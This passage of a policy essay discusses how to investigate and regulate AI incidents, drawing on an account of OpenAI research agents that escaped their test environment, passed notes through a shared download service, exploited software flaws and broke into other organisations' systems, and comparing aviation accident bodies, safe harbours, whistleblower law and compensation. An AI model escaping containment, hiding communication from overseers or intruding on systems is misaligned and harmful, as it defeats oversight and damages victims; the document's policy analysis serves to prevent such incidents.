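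An agent that has escaped through a hacked machine will probably not carry such a label. Investigators would then have to compare the victim's logs with the developer's, so a law could require developers to search their records when a victim supplies the times and addresses of an attack. None of this helps much with open-weight models, because the people who run them control the logs.

### Finding causes and checking the repair

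An investigation of an AI incident has to look for causes in the model's training as well as in the network. OpenAI's repair of the software service in early July failed within days because agents found a different, previously unknown flaw. The agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service where they could leave notes. OpenAI had also trained the research model during a period when agents had access to an earlier message board and the internet, and rebuilding a server could not undo anything the model had learned from that. METR's agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

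A serious check would give the same model the same kind of impossible task in a sealed copy of the repaired system and see whether it still tries to get out. It would also need many runs, since some of this behaviour is rare. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements, but it decided itself when to restart the tests.

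GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix the failures, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the plan. A regulator could set a date for each repair and require evidence that it works. After the most serious incidents, the developer could be required to get an outside investigator's agreement before restarting the same kind of run. A slow decision would be expensive, so the law should set a deadline for it and let unrelated work continue.

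Other developers need the lessons too, and some need them before the investigation ends. OpenAI told the maker of the software service about the first flaw on 6 July, which is normal practice for a software bug. The broader lesson, that agents can use a shared download service to communicate, became public only in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that have agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats from unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An agent that escapes on its own does not clearly fit any of these categories, though the flaw it used would count as a vulnerability. The institute also found it unclear how companies use the agreement. A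 government body could send all developers a short warning within days, without naming the company that had the incident.

### Lessons from accident investigation

In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and be limited to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would take the lead so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

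One proposed model for investigating AI incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not write the safety rules. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) works similarly. It investigates to prevent future accidents and leaves blame and compensation to other bodies.

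Aviation also has confidential channels for events too small for a full investigation. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can send reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally cannot use those reports to punish the people who sent them, unless an accident or crime was involved. Britain has a similar scheme, run by a charity.

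| | NTSB | AAIB | NASA's reporting system | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An accident | An accident or serious incident | A voluntary report | The company's invitation |
| Access to evidence | Can compel it | Can compel it | Whatever people send | Whatever the company agreed to share |
| Protection from use in court or enforcement | Its final reports cannot serve as evidence in damages claims | A court must approve the release of protected records | The FAA generally cannot use reports for penalties | No special protection |
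| Response to recommendations | Transport department must reply within 90 days | Recipients must reply within 90 days | No duty to act | No duty to act |

Courts can order accident investigators to give some of their evidence to the police. After a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in England in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police sought evidence held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The High Court gave them the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to investigators. The film did not depend on the pilot's cooperation, but pilots in future cases might stay silent if the police could read their statements. An AI law could similarly let courts release logs to the police while protecting what engineers tell investigators.

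*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical fields and discusses how those run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. People have less to fear from a body that cannot punish them. This favours having a separate body investigate AI incidents, even if a regulator receives the first report. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the skills to investigate, but it could not credibly investigate incidents in its own tests.

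An investigator without the power to order changes can fail to prevent accidents. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. After a near miss at the same spot in 2013, a working group had recommended removing or moving the helicopter route, according to Firehouse's *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had also long urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair told senators that the collision would not have happened if the airliner had carried this equipment, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. An investigator of AI incidents should therefore send its recommendations to a body that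 can enforce them, and that body should have a deadline to respond publicly.

The Washington investigation also took about a year, and AI developers would release several new models in that time. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, within about two months, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. An AI investigator could likewise publish warnings within weeks and its full findings later.

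Other differences from aviation are harder to deal with. Aircraft must meet detailed standards that investigators can check parts against, but AI has few agreed standards. A plane crash is also obvious, while investigators may depend on the AI company to learn that an incident happened. The records are also too large for people to read unaided. METR used free credits for its computing, which alone would otherwise have cost 4% of the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre. A public investigator would need its own computing budget and should avoid relying on a model that took part in the incident.

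Aviation also has international rules for accidents that involve more than one country. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can take part. No treaty gives countries similar rights after an AI incident. If one did, Australia would have led the investigation into the Medicare portal, and American officials would have helped get records from OpenAI.

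### Candour and liability

A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish much the same things. For example, OpenAI said that its on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert on 27 June. Anyone trying to prevent another attack should know this, but if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, its lawyers could use it to argue that OpenAI had two weeks' warning and failed to take reasonable care.

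Companies can protect themselves by writing less down or by having lawyers run the investigation to try to keep the findings confidential. Courts can still order disclosure, as an American court did in 2020 when it told the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach. Rulings like this help the victims in one case but give other companies a reason to ask for shorter reports.

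How much a frank report costs a company depends on the type of liability. The outcome of a negligence case can depend on what the company knew. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage its agents cause even if it was careful, so admitting that staff misjudged an alert adds less to what it owes. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act could work this way, depending on its final wording. A developer might still fear punitive damages or prosecution, where what it knew would matter.

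### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour limits how a report can be used against the company that filed it. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

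A safe harbour could let a careless company escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it, depending on its scope. The most limited kind keeps the report itself out of court. The 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure does this for the cyber incident reports it requires, and for documents that a company creates solely to prepare them. Original logs, emails and witness testimony can still be used as evidence. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could sue over the alert of 27 June, but it would have to prove its case using OpenAI's records and testimony from its staff, not the report.

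A second option is to waive fines for incidents that a company reports promptly. The FAA runs such a programme for airlines and other companies. The company must normally come forward before the regulator finds out, the violation must be inadvertent, and the company must stop it and make a lasting fix. This would give leading AI developers only a weak incentive to report, because fines under state laws are small and the developers have more to fear from lawsuits.

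Full immunity from lawsuits would give companies a strong incentive to report incidents, but victims would bear the losses. If OpenAI had received immunity for reporting the attack, Hugging Face could not have sued it over a break-in that OpenAI's staff had a chance to prevent. The objection about negligence is decisive against full immunity but much weaker against barring the report as evidence in court, because the victim can still sue and still has most of the evidence.

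Even that limited protection should apply only to complete reports made on time, and not to a company that lies, destroys records or knowingly lets a dangerous run continue. OpenAI would have lost this protection because of its delay in the Medicare case. The victim should receive the basic facts, such as which system an agent entered and when, with no restriction on their use. Otherwise, a victim unaware of a break-in could not use its right to sue.

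It is uncertain how much difference a safe harbour would make. OpenAI published a detailed and sometimes embarrassing account without one, even though Hugging Face had already gone to the police and several state attorneys general were interested in the case. But the attack was already public by then, so a better test is whether companies report incidents that nobody else has noticed. That is a good reason to start with a pilot that expires unless such reports increase.

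### Whistleblowers

If a company decides not to report an incident, its staff may be the only people who can. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers AI staff worry about are not illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

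California's SB 53 partly fills this gap because it also covers reports of catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to silence covered staff or punishing them for such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform directors at least every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule is valuable because retaliation is otherwise very hard to prove.

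Few people qualify for the law's whistleblower protections, however. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law protects only employees whose job deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the message board while working on something else would probably not qualify, nor would a contractor at an outside testing firm. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, so someone at OpenAI who was rightly alarmed in May by agents getting online might have struggled to show that it did.

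California's general whistleblower law might have protected an employee who reported a suspected crime once agents had broken into another company. An earlier warning is more useful, so the law should protect anyone who works on a model, including contractors, when they report the same control incidents that companies would have to report. Workers should also be able to go directly to the investigator. Requiring good faith would exclude malicious reports without making workers prove that a catastrophe was likely.

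Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants more protection for whistleblowers. British law protects workers who report danger to people's health and safety, while some American laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. But British law gives the most protection to workers who go to their employer or to an official body on an approved list, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to put on that list. Ministers could add a regulator when they create one, or add AISI sooner. This would help staff at Google DeepMind in London more than those in California, whom British employment law does not normally cover.

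### Compensation for victims

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also calls for better redress. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for people to have a way to seek redress when AI is used in decisions about them. A person wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system needs an explanation and a new decision, while an organisation that an AI agent has broken into needs evidence of what happened and money to repair its systems.

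English law may offer the second kind of victim little compensation. If an agent broke into a hospital trust's portal and took nothing, the trust might still spend £200,000 checking its systems, but courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. The trust would also have to sue a developer based abroad, and it could not do so if the developer never told it about the break-in.

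Parliament could make developers liable for the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion by their agents, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It could also make selling in Britain conditional on carrying insurance and naming a British representative to accept legal claims. The costs would be small for a frontier developer, but its insurer would have a financial reason to ask how well the developer contains its agents.
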